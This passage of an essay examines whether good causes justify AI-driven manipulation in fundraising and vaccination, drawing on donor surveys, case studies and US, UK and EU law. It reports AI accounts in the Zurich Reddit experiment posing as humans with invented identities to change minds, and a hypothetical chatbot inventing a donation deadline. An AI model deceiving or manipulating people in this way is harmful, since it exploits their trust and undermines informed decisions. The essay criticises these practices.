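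No charity in this example can easily stop alone, so the charities would do better to agree on limits, such as a shared list of people who don't want to hear from any of them. DellaVigna and colleagues mention this kind of list as one possible response to their findings, though they prefer letting people opt out of individual campaigns.

### What the public says about AI appeals

Donors who dislike AI may be reacting to secrecy more than to the technology. Chappell and Koshy (2026), in *Donor Perceptions of AI*, surveyed 1,020 American donors in September 2026 and asked which uses of AI by charities, from a list, concerned them. Bots posing as humans concerned 70.2% of donors, 20 points more than any other use, while AI support chatbots concerned 36.1%. Among donors who weren't worried about support chatbots, 63.2% still objected to bots posing as humans.

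But a charity that is open about using AI may lose donors. Although 77.0% of donors consider transparency about AI very important, 32.3% say they would be less likely to give after a charity announced that it was using AI, and only 11.0% say they would be more likely.

Donors' reluctance has persisted even as more of them have become familiar with AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the share who said they were very familiar with AI rose from 31.6% to 49.7%, while the share who said they would be less likely to give stayed at about 32%. Different people answered each year, so the results don't show whether individual donors changed their minds. Chappell and Koshy paid for the research themselves, and Koshy advises nonprofits on fundraising.

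Some donor survey results depend on how the question was asked. In 2026, when donors ranked the options, 21.0% put "nothing would make me comfortable" ahead of every safeguard. In 2025, when they could tick as many options as they liked, only 3% ticked that one.

The British public seems no keener. In YouGov's November 2026 survey, *Bots for good?*, 59% of adults opposed AI-personalized donation appeals and 69% opposed invented stories and images of beneficiaries. Civil Society reports that only 14% accepted appeals based on a donor's past gifts. Even when AI-written stories were about real people and someone had checked them, 44% objected and 31% accepted them. No use of AI won majority approval, not even summarizing research for staff.

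### What people do when they don't know

The experiments in which AI raised more money than people did don't necessarily contradict these opinions. The participants who talked to an AI about Save the Children didn't know whether they were talking to a person, which is close to what American donors object to most. Their donations therefore don't show that they don't mind being persuaded by an AI.

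The surveys don't show what donors would do either. People often say one thing in a survey and do another, and "less likely to give" could mean anything from canceling a monthly donation to hesitating for a moment.

Until a charity tests this on its own donors, we can only estimate how much it might lose. Suppose every donor who says they would be less likely to give stopped completely, and nobody else gave more. AI would then have to raise 48% more from the remaining donors for the charity to break even. In the experiments on written appeals, AI raised only 12% to 27% more than human writers, so on these assumptions a charity that announced it was using AI for its letters would lose money. In conversation, AI raised more than three times as much as professional canvassers, which would easily cover the loss if the remaining donors responded as the participants did. The true loss is probably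 smaller, since few of the donors who say they would be less likely to give will stop altogether.

A charity that hides its use of AI avoids this loss until donors find out. Those donors then have two reasons to leave: they dislike the AI, and the charity hid it from them.

### A fake vaccination campaign

Deceiving people for a good cause can harm organizations that had no part in it. In 2011 the CIA ran a fake vaccination campaign in the Pakistani city of Abbottabad, hoping to get DNA from children in the compound where it suspected Osama bin Laden was hiding. *The Guardian* revealed the operation that July, two months after American forces found him. The Pakistani Taliban had long accused vaccinators of being spies and of sterilizing Muslim girls, and they used the news to step up their campaign against vaccination. *Scientific American* reported that villagers near the Afghan border chased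 away genuine vaccine workers, and that Taliban commanders cited the operation when they banned polio vaccination in some areas.

*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) estimated how much this reduced vaccination. It tested whether rates fell further in districts with strong support for Islamist parties, where parents were more likely to believe the Taliban's claims. Comparing only children born before and after the news would not have been enough, because vaccination rates also change for other reasons.

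Suppose the vaccination rate fell from 70% to 68% in a district with little Islamist support, and from 70% to 50% in a district with a lot. The 2-point fall might have happened anyway, so the method would attribute the other 18 points to the news and the propaganda that followed. In the actual data, vaccination rates fell 23% to 39% in districts with strong Islamist support, relative to districts with little. The method doesn't measure any loss of trust that all districts shared, so the total damage may have been greater.

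Other evidence supports this explanation. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann report that vaccination had followed similar trends in these districts before the news. Afterwards, the number of vaccination drives didn't fall more in the Islamist districts than elsewhere, so a shortage of vaccinators doesn't explain the difference. Girls' vaccination rates fell more than boys', as expected if parents believed the sterilization rumor. Parents also became less likely to take sick children to formal health workers, even though the operation had nothing to do with ordinary treatment.

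The size of this effect can't be used to estimate the harm from a charity's chatbot. A foreign intelligence agency had used medical care as a cover for spying, which made an existing conspiracy theory partly true. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021) point out that groups trying to spread mistrust can make the damage worse, and few children's charities face opponents like the Taliban. A charity that makes a donor feel too guilty but does treat sick children has also betrayed her much less.

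But some of the same conditions apply to charities. Parents can't easily judge from experience whether a vaccine works, and donors can't see what happens to their money, so both have to rely on the reputation of whoever is asking. The deception in Pakistan harmed children and vaccinators who had no part in it, just as one charity's scandal can hurt other charities. Many people would also say that the CIA had a good cause, but that didn't reassure parents.

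The closest comparison is a health agency whose chatbot lies about a vaccine. Anti-vaccine activists already say that health agencies manipulate parents, and they would be right in at least this case. The agency should expect some parents to trust its other advice less, though probably not on the scale seen in Pakistan.

### Whether these costs change the sum

Someone who cares only about consequences can often dismiss the discomfort of saying no. If a dollar does 100 times as much good for a starving child as for the person who gives it, the 24 cents left over from an unannounced visit does $24 worth of good, while the household loses $1.10. If a charity does little good with its money, the same discomfort could easily outweigh the benefits. So the discomfort matters least for the causes that do the most good, whose supporters are also the most tempted to manipulate people.

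Diverted gifts and lost trust are harder to dismiss, because they do more harm when the cause is more important. If $5,000 saves a life, taking $5,000 from an equally effective charity means that charity saves one fewer life. The health agency's reason for promoting vaccination is also a reason to worry about anything, including lost trust, that might make parents refuse it.

Honest appeals can also annoy people and take money from other charities. These harms are reasons to ask less often and to let people opt out, but they are objections to manipulation only where it adds pressure or diverts more money. To choose between an honest chatbot and a manipulative one, a charity has to compare the extra money manipulation would raise with the extra harm it would do, including the risk that people find out.

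Suppose a charity raises £10 million a year, including £1 million through an honest chatbot. A manipulative chatbot would raise 20% more, or an extra £200,000 a year, but a scandal would cost the charity a tenth of its income for two years, or £2 million. A year of manipulation would then reduce the charity's expected income if the chance of a scandal were more than 10%. If the scandal would also cost similar charities £2 million in total, manipulation would reduce the charities' combined expected income if that chance were more than 5%.

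The risk is greater for vaccination because exposing the manipulation could affect parents who never used the chatbot. Suppose an agency has 100,000 conversations and manipulation adds five vaccinations per 1,000, or 500 in total. If exposure reduced vaccination by one percentage point in a population of one million children, 10,000 fewer children would be vaccinated. On these numbers, the agency should stay honest unless the chance of exposure is below 5%.

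These numbers are invented, and a charity with a larger gain or a smaller risk could get a different answer. But the experiments give little reason to expect large gains from manipulation, so even a modest risk of exposure could outweigh the gain. A charity could ignore that risk only if it were sure its manipulation would stay secret, which is unlikely when thousands of people have the conversations on their phones. The case for honest AI conversations is much stronger, as long as they bring in enough new money and people can easily refuse.

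## Who decides that a cause is good

A charity that weighs the gains from manipulation against the risk of a scandal makes both estimates itself, and it also judges how much good its own work does. So a rule that permits manipulation for good causes in practice permits it for everyone who believes their cause is good, including those who are wrong.

People who claim a good cause can be wrong in different ways. A charity may honestly believe that its school program helps children when it teaches them nothing. Groups for and against legal abortion may agree on every medical fact and still regard each other's success as a disaster. A fraudster may raise money for a hospital that doesn't exist. Better evidence could correct the charity, but it wouldn't settle the abortion dispute, and only enforcement will stop the fraudster. Yet they would all justify using persuasive AI in the same words, and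 a donor talking to their chatbots couldn't easily tell them apart. Some cases are mixed, such as a director who suspects that her program has stopped working and avoids finding out.

### The Zurich experiment

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to reply to these posts. The accounts made 1,783 comments and won 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

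*Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' anonymous draft, reports that AI models wrote 16 replies to each post and another model chose the one to publish. For some posts, software first read the person's last 100 posts and comments to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. Replies that used this profile earned a delta 18% of the time, compared with 17% for replies without it and 3% for human comments. The draft leaves out posts that people later deleted, which reduced the sample from 1,061 posts to 478. If people who weren't persuaded were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's reported success rates are too high.

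The AI often posed as a particular kind of person. The moderators' announcement, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analyzed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a personal identity and 65% appealed to personal experience, which an AI does not have. The figures are approximate because the researchers used a language model to classify the comments.

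The researchers defended the study as serving a good cause. They told the moderators that revealing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that people on this forum ask for arguments against their views. They apologized for breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI but said the subject was so important that "it was crucial to conduct a study of this kind". Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that they also argued their work could help online communities protect themselves from malicious uses of AI.

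Part of this defense is reasonable. People on the forum had invited persuasion, unlike a donor who gets an unexpected text. And the draft points out that paid volunteers who know they are in a study may behave differently from people in an ordinary discussion.

Researchers can study hidden persuasion with consent. Velez and colleagues warned participants that they might see persuasive information before giving them a chatbot that covertly argued with them for eight weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained consent without telling people whether they would be talking to a person or an AI. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers warned people that the information might be inaccurate and corrected the AI's false claims afterwards. None of these studies reproduces an ordinary forum, so the Zurich team would have lost some realism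 by using their methods.

The team could also have asked the moderators, who said they would have refused. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* suggests asking the forum's members beforehand whether they would, in general, accept some deceptive posts for research, which would have kept the particular posts secret. The reader expects most members would also have said no, but a likely refusal is a poor reason not to ask.

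Even if the researchers needed secrecy, much of what they did was unnecessary. The AI's success rate was about one percentage point higher when it profiled people, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers could have forbidden the AI to invent a personal history and still learned whether it changed minds.

The team was also a poor judge of harm. A researcher reviewed every comment before posting it, but still let through the invented rape victim and, according to The Decoder, a comment arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. The researchers even told the profiling software that ethics was not a concern because users had given informed consent, though no user had. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instruction.

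An ethics committee examined the plan in 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. But its advice wasn't binding. The moderators say the team later switched from arguments based on values to personalized ones without consulting the committee again. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university says that the lead researcher left before the study began and that the researchers are responsible.

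The moderators filed a complaint asking for an apology and for the results to stay unpublished. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and its chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, because it considered the insights important and the risks minimal. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers then apologized, said they had acted in good faith and decided not to publish.

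The researchers may well have acted in good faith. They originally wanted to find out whether AI could reduce political polarization, and the danger they wanted to expose is real. But good faith didn't make them better at judging whether they needed to deceive people. They put at risk the kind of community they hoped to protect. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether the forum's members would still trust that they were talking to people.

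### The Pentagon's campaign against a vaccine

In spring 2020 the American military began a secret campaign to discredit China's Covid aid. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) identified at least 300 fake accounts on X, then called Twitter, that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation in the Philippines. The accounts posed as Filipinos and attacked Chinese masks, test kits and Sinovac's vaccine, the first available there. In Central Asia and the Middle East, other accounts told Muslims that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin, although Sinovac said its vaccine did not. The campaign predates today's chatbots, but AI would make a similar one much cheaper to run.

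The officials had a purpose that many Americans would support. China was spreading a false story that an American had brought the virus to Wuhan. It was also gaining influence by offering vaccines, and when the Philippine president asked for early access to them, he said he would stop challenging China's claims in the South China Sea. But the officials gave little thought to the people who might go unvaccinated, and a senior officer told Reuters, "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective."

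By June 2021, only 2.1 million of the 114 million people in the Philippines were fully vaccinated. An earlier scare over a dengue vaccine had already made Filipinos wary, and Reuters couldn't determine how many people had seen the posts or whether anyone died because of them. The officials ran the campaign without knowing what effect it would have.

At least six senior State Department officials objected to the military's propaganda, saying a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear. The military had needed an embassy's approval for such operations in peacetime, until a secret order in 2019 let commanders bypass the diplomats. Facebook also warned the Pentagon, which promised to stop spreading Covid propaganda but didn't. The White House ordered an end to it in spring 2021, though some deceptive posts continued into the summer.

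In 2024 the Pentagon told the Philippines that it had made "some missteps" and that the campaign was "misaligned with our priorities", according to a document described in Reuters' *U.S. told Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024). The Pentagon's internal review had faulted military leaders for not controlling their contractors and the main contractor for not hiding the accounts well enough.

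The soldiers and diplomats disagreed partly about facts, such as whether the operation would damage relations with the Philippines if it became known. They also seem to have disagreed about how much weight to give Filipino lives relative to American influence, and better evidence wouldn't have resolved that. A charity is far less likely to endanger anyone, but it can make a similar mistake. If it judges its chatbot by the number of children treated, it will overlook harm to donors, such as a widow who can no longer pay her heating bill.

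### Judging a method by whose side it serves

People also find a method less objectionable when their own side uses it. *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions* (Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers, 2017) reports four experiments that tested this with nudges. In one, 462 American adults read about techniques such as enrolling people in a program automatically or telling them what others do. Each technique came with a randomly assigned example that served either a liberal aim, such as getting more poor people to claim food assistance, or a conservative one, such as getting more rich people to claim a tax break. Participants were then told to set the example aside and rate how ethical, coercive and manipulative the technique was in general.

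People couldn't set aside the politics of an example when rating the techniques it illustrated. Very liberal people rated the techniques 0.62 standard deviations more favorably after a liberal example than after a conservative one, while very conservative people rated them 0.26 standard deviations more favorably after the conservative example. In another experiment, people's opinion of automatic pension enrollment depended on whether they had read that the Bush or the Obama administration enforced it.

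Experience in government didn't remove the bias. Among 107 senior state and local officials, the bias of the most partisan was estimated at 0.73 and 0.85 standard deviations. The estimates were as large among 48 mayors, but with so small a sample, that result could be due to chance. When the researchers removed the political examples and names in the first two experiments, liberals and conservatives rated the nudges about equally.

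These experiments concern mild techniques and party politics, so they don't show how fundraisers judge guilt trips. But they give a charity's staff good reason to distrust their feeling that their own chatbot isn't manipulative. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest guidelines that don't depend on any particular goal. A charity could also have reviewers read its chatbot's messages rewritten for a cause they dislike. The reviewers should assume both versions' claims are equally true, because the truth of an appeal affects whether it is manipulative. If the staff of an animal charity would object to a hunting group's chatbot bringing up a man's dead father when he hesitates, they shouldn't let their own chatbot do it.

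### When many groups decide separately

Even unbiased, well-meaning groups would manipulate people too often if each decided for itself. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Each group estimates how much good an action would do and acts if the estimate is positive. Some estimates are too high and others too low. If the action is in fact harmful, the groups that see this do nothing, and the group that most overestimates its value is the most likely to act.

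For example, ten health groups might each consider having a chatbot exaggerate the danger of flu. Suppose this would do more harm than good, because parents who found out would stop believing all ten. Each group has a 10% chance of misjudging this. If *p* is that chance and *N* is the number of groups, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* = 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

If ten groups judge independently and each has a one in ten chance of making a mistake, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will. The chance is 41% with five groups and 88% with twenty. Cheap AI makes this worse because more groups can afford to run a persuasion campaign.

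The formula assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same study, they would be right or wrong together. The chance that any group went ahead would then be only 10%, but if one did, all ten would. On average, one group makes the mistake in either case.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that a group in this position should be less willing to act alone. It could share its evidence with the others, or ask why none of them has acted. In one version of their model, a group deciding alone should act on any positive estimate, but if four groups could act, each should do so only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. The groups could also vote. If ten independent groups are each wrong 10% of the time, the chance that six or more wrongly vote to exaggerate is about 1 in 6,800.

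Charities won't make very independent judgments, because they all need money and read much the same research. Bostrom and colleagues mention that everyone affected might deserve a vote, which here would include donors and parents. Such a vote would be hard to organize, but asking a representative sample of donors about a proposed method would be fairly cheap.

The obvious objection is that people who acted alone have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. The blog post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler as examples, and argues that people already face enough pressure to conform. If reformers had needed a majority's approval, many good causes would have started much later.

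But this is a better defense of unpopular causes than of manipulation. Ellsberg gave the public true information that it could judge for itself. A group that thinks everyone else is wrong about farm animals can make its case honestly without anyone's permission, but it needs people's agreement to manipulate them, because manipulation removes their chance to notice if it is wrong.

The unilateralist's curse also applies only to groups that share an idea of the common good. When two sides disagree about abortion, a vote among campaign groups mostly shows which side has more groups. The case for identical rules is simpler there, because neither side would accept rules that let only the other use persuasive AI.

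### One act or a rule for everyone

A fundraiser might accept all this and still argue that her own manipulation would do more good than harm because her charity saves lives. She may be right about that single act, but a regulator or an AI company has to choose a rule that will also apply to people who are just as confident but wrong. Some consequentialists think individuals should decide the same way, by asking which rules would have the best results if people generally accepted them.

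A short calculation shows when a general license fails. Let *q* be the share of its users whose cause is good, *g* the extra good each of them does by manipulating people instead of persuading them honestly, and *h* the harm that each other user does. Let *t* be the cost of lost trust per user. The license does more good than harm only if:

*qg* > (1 − *q*)*h* + *t*

Suppose 100 groups use the license and 80 of them have good causes. If each of the 80 does one extra unit of good and each of the other 20 does five units of harm, the license produces 80 units of good and 100 of harm, not counting any lost trust. More than 83% of the groups would need good causes for the good to equal the harm. If the other 20 groups did only one unit of harm each, the good would exceed the harm by 60 units, so the argument doesn't rule out every license.

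The experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that permission to deceive helps people whose case is false much more than people whose case is true. If the same is true of fundraising, *g* is small for charities with a sound case and *h* is large for everyone else. On contested issues, rival groups that both use this permission may also cancel out each other's gains, while the people they manipulate are still harmed.

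The fundraiser can fairly complain that a strict rule stops her from doing some real good because of other people's mistakes. But her certainty doesn't justify an exception, because the mistaken groups are certain too. She would need evidence that somebody else could check.

### Certifying the clear cases

Defenders of a license can therefore propose that an outside body decide who gets it. They say some causes are clear enough. Measles kills children, and health authorities across the world recommend the vaccine that prevents it. A body such as the World Health Organization could certify measles vaccination and refuse to certify abortion campaigns or hospitals that don't exist.

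Certification is the best reply to the problem of self-judgment, and it improves the result. If 99 of every 100 certified groups have good causes, the same figures give 99 units of good and 5 of harm. The license would then fail only if lost trust did at least 0.94 units of harm per group.

But the certifier has to judge the method as well as the cause. Children should have the measles vaccine, which doesn't show that an agency must deceive their parents. An honest chatbot can give parents plenty of good reasons to vaccinate. The vaccine is also unsuitable for some children, such as those with severely weakened immune systems, and a chatbot allowed to hide the risks could mislead the few parents who most need to know about them.

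Approval must also be binding and cover later changes. The Zurich ethics committee gave sensible advice that the researchers could ignore, and American diplomats had already lost their power to stop the Pentagon when the pandemic began. Certifiers can make mistakes too, and Bostrom and colleagues warn that deferring to an institution may mean deferring to its biases.

Another difficulty is that, in an emergency, the case for manipulating people looks strongest before anyone has had time to check it. China was still testing its vaccines when the Pentagon's campaign began, so the officials could say that doubts were reasonable. The World Health Organization approved Sinovac only later.

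Even a perfect certifier would have to decide whether to tell the public what it had approved. If it announced that measles campaigns may deceive parents, parents would have reason to distrust those campaigns. If it kept this secret, it would fail the publicity test, and a leak could do the kind of damage that the CIA's fake vaccination campaign did in Pakistan. An agency can avoid this choice by seeking approval only for methods it is willing to describe to parents, such as showing them real but frightening photographs of children with measles.

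## What laws, professional codes and AI developers allow

Existing laws don't designate any cause as good enough to justify manipulation. When they favor good causes, they do so by type of organization, so a charity whose school program teaches children nothing is treated the same as one that saves lives. The advantages mostly concern whom a charity may contact and what it must disclose. American law favors charities the most, the European Union's AI Act treats them like everyone else, and Britain's fundraising code holds them to stricter standards than shops.

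### What American charities may do that companies may not

US federal law generally requires companies to get written consent before they make sales calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice. Tax-exempt nonprofits can make such calls to home landlines without consent, but since 2023 they can make only three in 30 days and must offer a way to opt out. The National Do Not Call Registry, which people join to avoid sales calls, doesn't stop charities from calling. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial, so these limits also apply to a chatbot that sounds like a person.

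The exemption doesn't cover mobile phones, so a nonprofit still needs consent to call one with an AI voice, though not in writing. Congress wrote the law in 1991, before automated calls could answer questions. The law restricts texts much less. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the federal limits on automatic dialing apply only to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. A charity doesn't need such equipment to text its own donors, so it may need a donor's permission to phone her with an AI but not to have the same conversation by text.

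Congress could repeal these exemptions, but it couldn't easily remove the First Amendment protection that the Supreme Court has given charitable appeals. In *Village of Schaumburg v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1980), the Court struck down a local rule that kept charities from soliciting door to door unless they spent at least 75% of their receipts on charitable purposes. It reasoned that people who ask for donations usually also give information and argue for a cause, so a government can't regulate their appeals as if they were only selling something.

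*Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) concerned a North Carolina law that limited what professional fundraisers could charge and made them tell potential donors what share of the money they had collected over the past year had gone to charities. The Court rejected both rules. It suggested that the state could publish the figures itself and could still make fundraisers disclose that they are professionals.

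Noggle considers a fundraising appeal manipulative if it leaves out very high overheads. But under *Riley*, an American state can't require every paid fundraiser to volunteer that information, however much it would matter to the donor. A rule requiring chatbots to say they are AI would probably have a better chance in court, because it resembles the short disclosure of professional status that the justices were willing to accept.

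The First Amendment doesn't protect fraud. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), a company raising money for a veterans' charity kept 85 cents of every dollar. Illinois alleged that the company had told donors 90% or more would go to veterans. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed but said that a high fee isn't fraud by itself. The state must show that the fundraiser knowingly made a false statement about something important and meant to mislead donors.

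That standard is easier to apply to a telemarketer who lies than to a chatbot. Suppose a charity tells its chatbot to raise as much as possible, and the chatbot invents a deadline for matching gifts. The charity may not know about the invented deadline, and it is unclear what it would mean for the software to know. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if the charity had read the transcripts and left the chatbot running, so the law could give a careless charity a reason not to read them.

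California's bot disclosure law, passed in 2018, has a different gap. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to deceive the person in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. As passed, the law doesn't stop a charity from using a bot that poses as a human to raise donations or collect signatures for a petition to save a woodland, even though American donors say bots posing as humans are their biggest concern.

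None of this shows that good ends excuse manipulation. The Supreme Court protected charitable appeals because it distrusted governments to judge which appeals deserve a hearing. The protection covers foolish causes as well as excellent ones, and it leaves open whether a charity wrongs a grieving donor by using that freedom to pressure her.

### Texting supporters in Britain

Since 5 February 2026, charities in Britain have been able to send fundraising emails, texts and direct messages to some supporters who never agreed to receive them. This permission is called the "charitable purposes soft opt-in" because it relies on people not objecting when they had the chance. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the rules, announced its final guidance in *Charities given new flexibility to contact supporters under data law change* (2026).

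Only charities can use the new rule, but it mostly gives fundraisers what shops already had, rather than a special license for good causes. Sellers had their own soft opt-in, which charities could use to sell tea from an online shop but not to ask for donations. According to the ICO's *How do we comply with the PECR electronic mail marketing rules?*, the two permissions differ as follows.

| | Sellers | Charities |
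|---|---|---|
| How the person gave their details | While buying something or negotiating to buy it | While supporting the charity's purposes or showing an interest in them |
| What the messages may promote | The sender's own similar products and services | The charity's purposes |
| Opting out | When giving their details and in every message | When giving their details and in every message |
| Bought lists | Not allowed | Not allowed |

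The charity version is somewhat looser, because showing an interest in endangered animals is a lower threshold than asking for a quote. But typing an email address to use the wifi in a charity's café doesn't count as showing an interest in its work, and neither does giving a phone number while asking for emergency food. The rule also excludes details that a donor gave to a separate fundraising website and any that a charity collected before the rule began. A campaign group that isn't legally a charity can't use the rule, however good its cause.

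The permission also covers only making contact, so an AI system could now text many more people than before but has no extra freedom in what it says to them. Giving each person a simple way to opt out also costs little, if the doorstep experiment near Chicago is a guide. The greater danger is that many charities can now write to the same person, since each needs only one sign of interest.

### Europe's ban on harmful manipulation

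Article 5 of the EU's AI Act contains the nearest thing to a general legal ban on manipulation by AI. It has applied since February 2025 and makes no distinction between charities, companies and campaigns. Four conditions must all hold before it forbids an AI system:

1. Someone puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
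3. These techniques materially distort a person's behavior, or aim to. They appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision and lead her to one she wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The result causes significant harm to her or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation. It applies even if the system uses no deceptive technique, but the threshold of harm is the same. Fines for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

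The European Commission has published guidelines on how it reads the article, but they aren't binding. The EU's Court of Justice has the final word (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the deception doesn't have to be intentional. A charity therefore couldn't defend itself by showing that its chatbot had learned guilt-tripping without instructions. On this point European law is stricter than American fraud law.

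The guidelines also describe "lawful persuasion", which the ban does not cover. Such persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it "explains the AI System's objectives and functioning". This is close to the demanding version of the publicity test. Personalizing a message is not manipulative in itself. *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, an analysis on the legal blog Inside Privacy, notes that the concern is with techniques that subvert people's autonomy or exploit their vulnerabilities.

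However, an appeal that doesn't qualify as lawful persuasion can still be outside the ban. Suppose the flood charity's chatbot tells a retired teacher in Dublin that she couldn't save her pupil but can save these children, and she gives €40. A regulator could argue that the message was manipulative and that she wouldn't have given otherwise. But she can spare the money, the charity spends it on flood victims as promised, and she feels fine a week later, so significant harm would be hard to find. DLA Piper reports that, under the guidelines, uses unlikely to cause such harm are in principle outside the ban.

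This threshold fits awkwardly with the law's purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the aim of these bans as preserving people's ability to make autonomous decisions. The teacher lost some of that ability, which is a process harm, but Article 5 applies only when manipulation also leads to a serious outcome. The law treats charities and shops alike, so a shop that used the same trick to sell her a €40 scarf would probably escape the ban too.

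A regulator has some room to argue that the chatbot causes significant harm. The law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as possibilities. Severity matters, but so do scale, cumulative effects, duration, reversibility and the person's vulnerability. If the chatbot obtained €40 each from 50,000 people, the charity would have €2 million that honest appeals might not have raised. Someone could call that significant harm to a group, but the charity would answer that each donor lost only €40, and it isn't clear who would win.

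The ban is much more likely to apply if the chatbot persuades a man with dementia to give away €300 a month that he needs for rent. It could also apply to a health agency that hides a vaccine's risks from a parent whose child has a severely weakened immune system. The agency couldn't defend itself by pointing to the children its campaign protected, because nothing in Article 5 lets an organization justify significant harm to some people by the good it does for others. None of the other laws rules out a good cause as a defense so clearly, though Article 5 does so only when the harm is serious.

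Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, examines therapy chatbots and argues that the Act covers harm that builds up over time but is unlikely to prevent harm from long, seemingly insignificant conversations. A charity's chatbot that wrote to a lonely widow every morning would raise the same problem. No single message would look harmful, and she might have no complaint until she added up her donations.

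### Telling people that they are talking to AI

The AI Act's disclosure rules have no such threshold. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI chatbot, unless this is already obvious. The rule applies whether the chatbot is selling shoes or raising money for a hospital, so it covers cases that California's law does not.

The EU postponed several parts of the Act in July 2026. Providers of AI systems that were already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to add hidden, machine-readable marks to what those systems generate. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that this delay doesn't extend to chatbot disclosure. A charity that has used the same chatbot since 2025 therefore can't wait until December to have it identify itself as AI.

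The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) explains that, under the EU's AI Act, providers must design chatbots to tell users they are interacting with AI, while organizations that use AI must label deepfakes. A charity that rents a chatbot can largely rely on the supplier for the first duty, but it has to label any deepfakes it publishes. It must also tell people if it uses software to infer their emotions from biometric data such as their voice. The Act doesn't require this when a chatbot infers from someone's typed words that they feel guilty, although the chatbot could use the information in the same way.

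Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the Act covers systems whose output people use in the EU, even if the organisation using them is based elsewhere. An American charity that texts donors in Dublin therefore has to meet a standard that may not apply to its texts in San Diego. According to the summary, the fine for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

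Disclosure corrects a donor's false belief about who is writing to her, but it does little about guilt or pressure. The think tank interface told the Commission that disclosure is a useful first step but doesn't protect people well enough on its own. Krook cites evidence that AI labels can increase people's trust in a system, and a study in which some people still thought a chatbot was human after it had identified itself. If labels increase donors' trust too, complying fully with Article 50 could make a charity's chatbot more persuasive. That is a reason to add other rules rather than drop disclosure, because a donor who wants to avoid AI appeals needs to know which ones they are.

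### Stricter rules for British fundraisers

The Fundraising Regulator's *Code of Fundraising Practice* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025, requires British fundraisers to work in a way that reflects well on fundraising in general. Shops have no similar duty to protect the reputation of other shops. This rule for fundraisers follows the theory that they should protect public trust. The regulator uses it to forbid undue pressure, unreasonable persistence and ignoring a request to end the conversation.

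The code also bars charities from misleading people by exaggerating or leaving out information, and it requires evidence for any claim that people are likely to take literally. Charities must not exploit a donor's mistakes, and they must take reasonable steps to let people make an informed decision. A chatbot that described only a charity's most successful project could break these rules even if everything it said was true, but American fraud law might not prohibit this.

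Paid fundraisers in England, Wales and Scotland must by law tell donors how much they will earn from an appeal, or give an estimate. A company that runs a charity's chatbot and takes a share of the gifts could count as a paid fundraiser, and the chatbot would then have to explain the company's fee before asking for a card number. The US Supreme Court struck down a similar North Carolina rule for paid fundraisers.

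Britain's protection for vulnerable donors is unusually broad. A charity may not take advantage of a donor's "trust, lack of knowledge, apparent need for care and support, or vulnerable circumstances". That surely covers a widower's grief, which might fall outside Europe's ban because the ban lists only age, disability and social or economic situation. Charities must refuse a gift if they have reason to believe that the donor can't make an informed decision, and return it if they find out later that the donor couldn't. The regulator expects them to stay alert to signs of this, but not to assess every donor.

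AI makes this duty both easier and harder to meet. A chatbot processes every word a donor types, so it could detect that she has asked the same question three times and pass her to a person. But software that can detect confusion can also learn to exploit it to raise more money. The charity has to decide which behavior to train for and check the transcripts to see whether the training worked.

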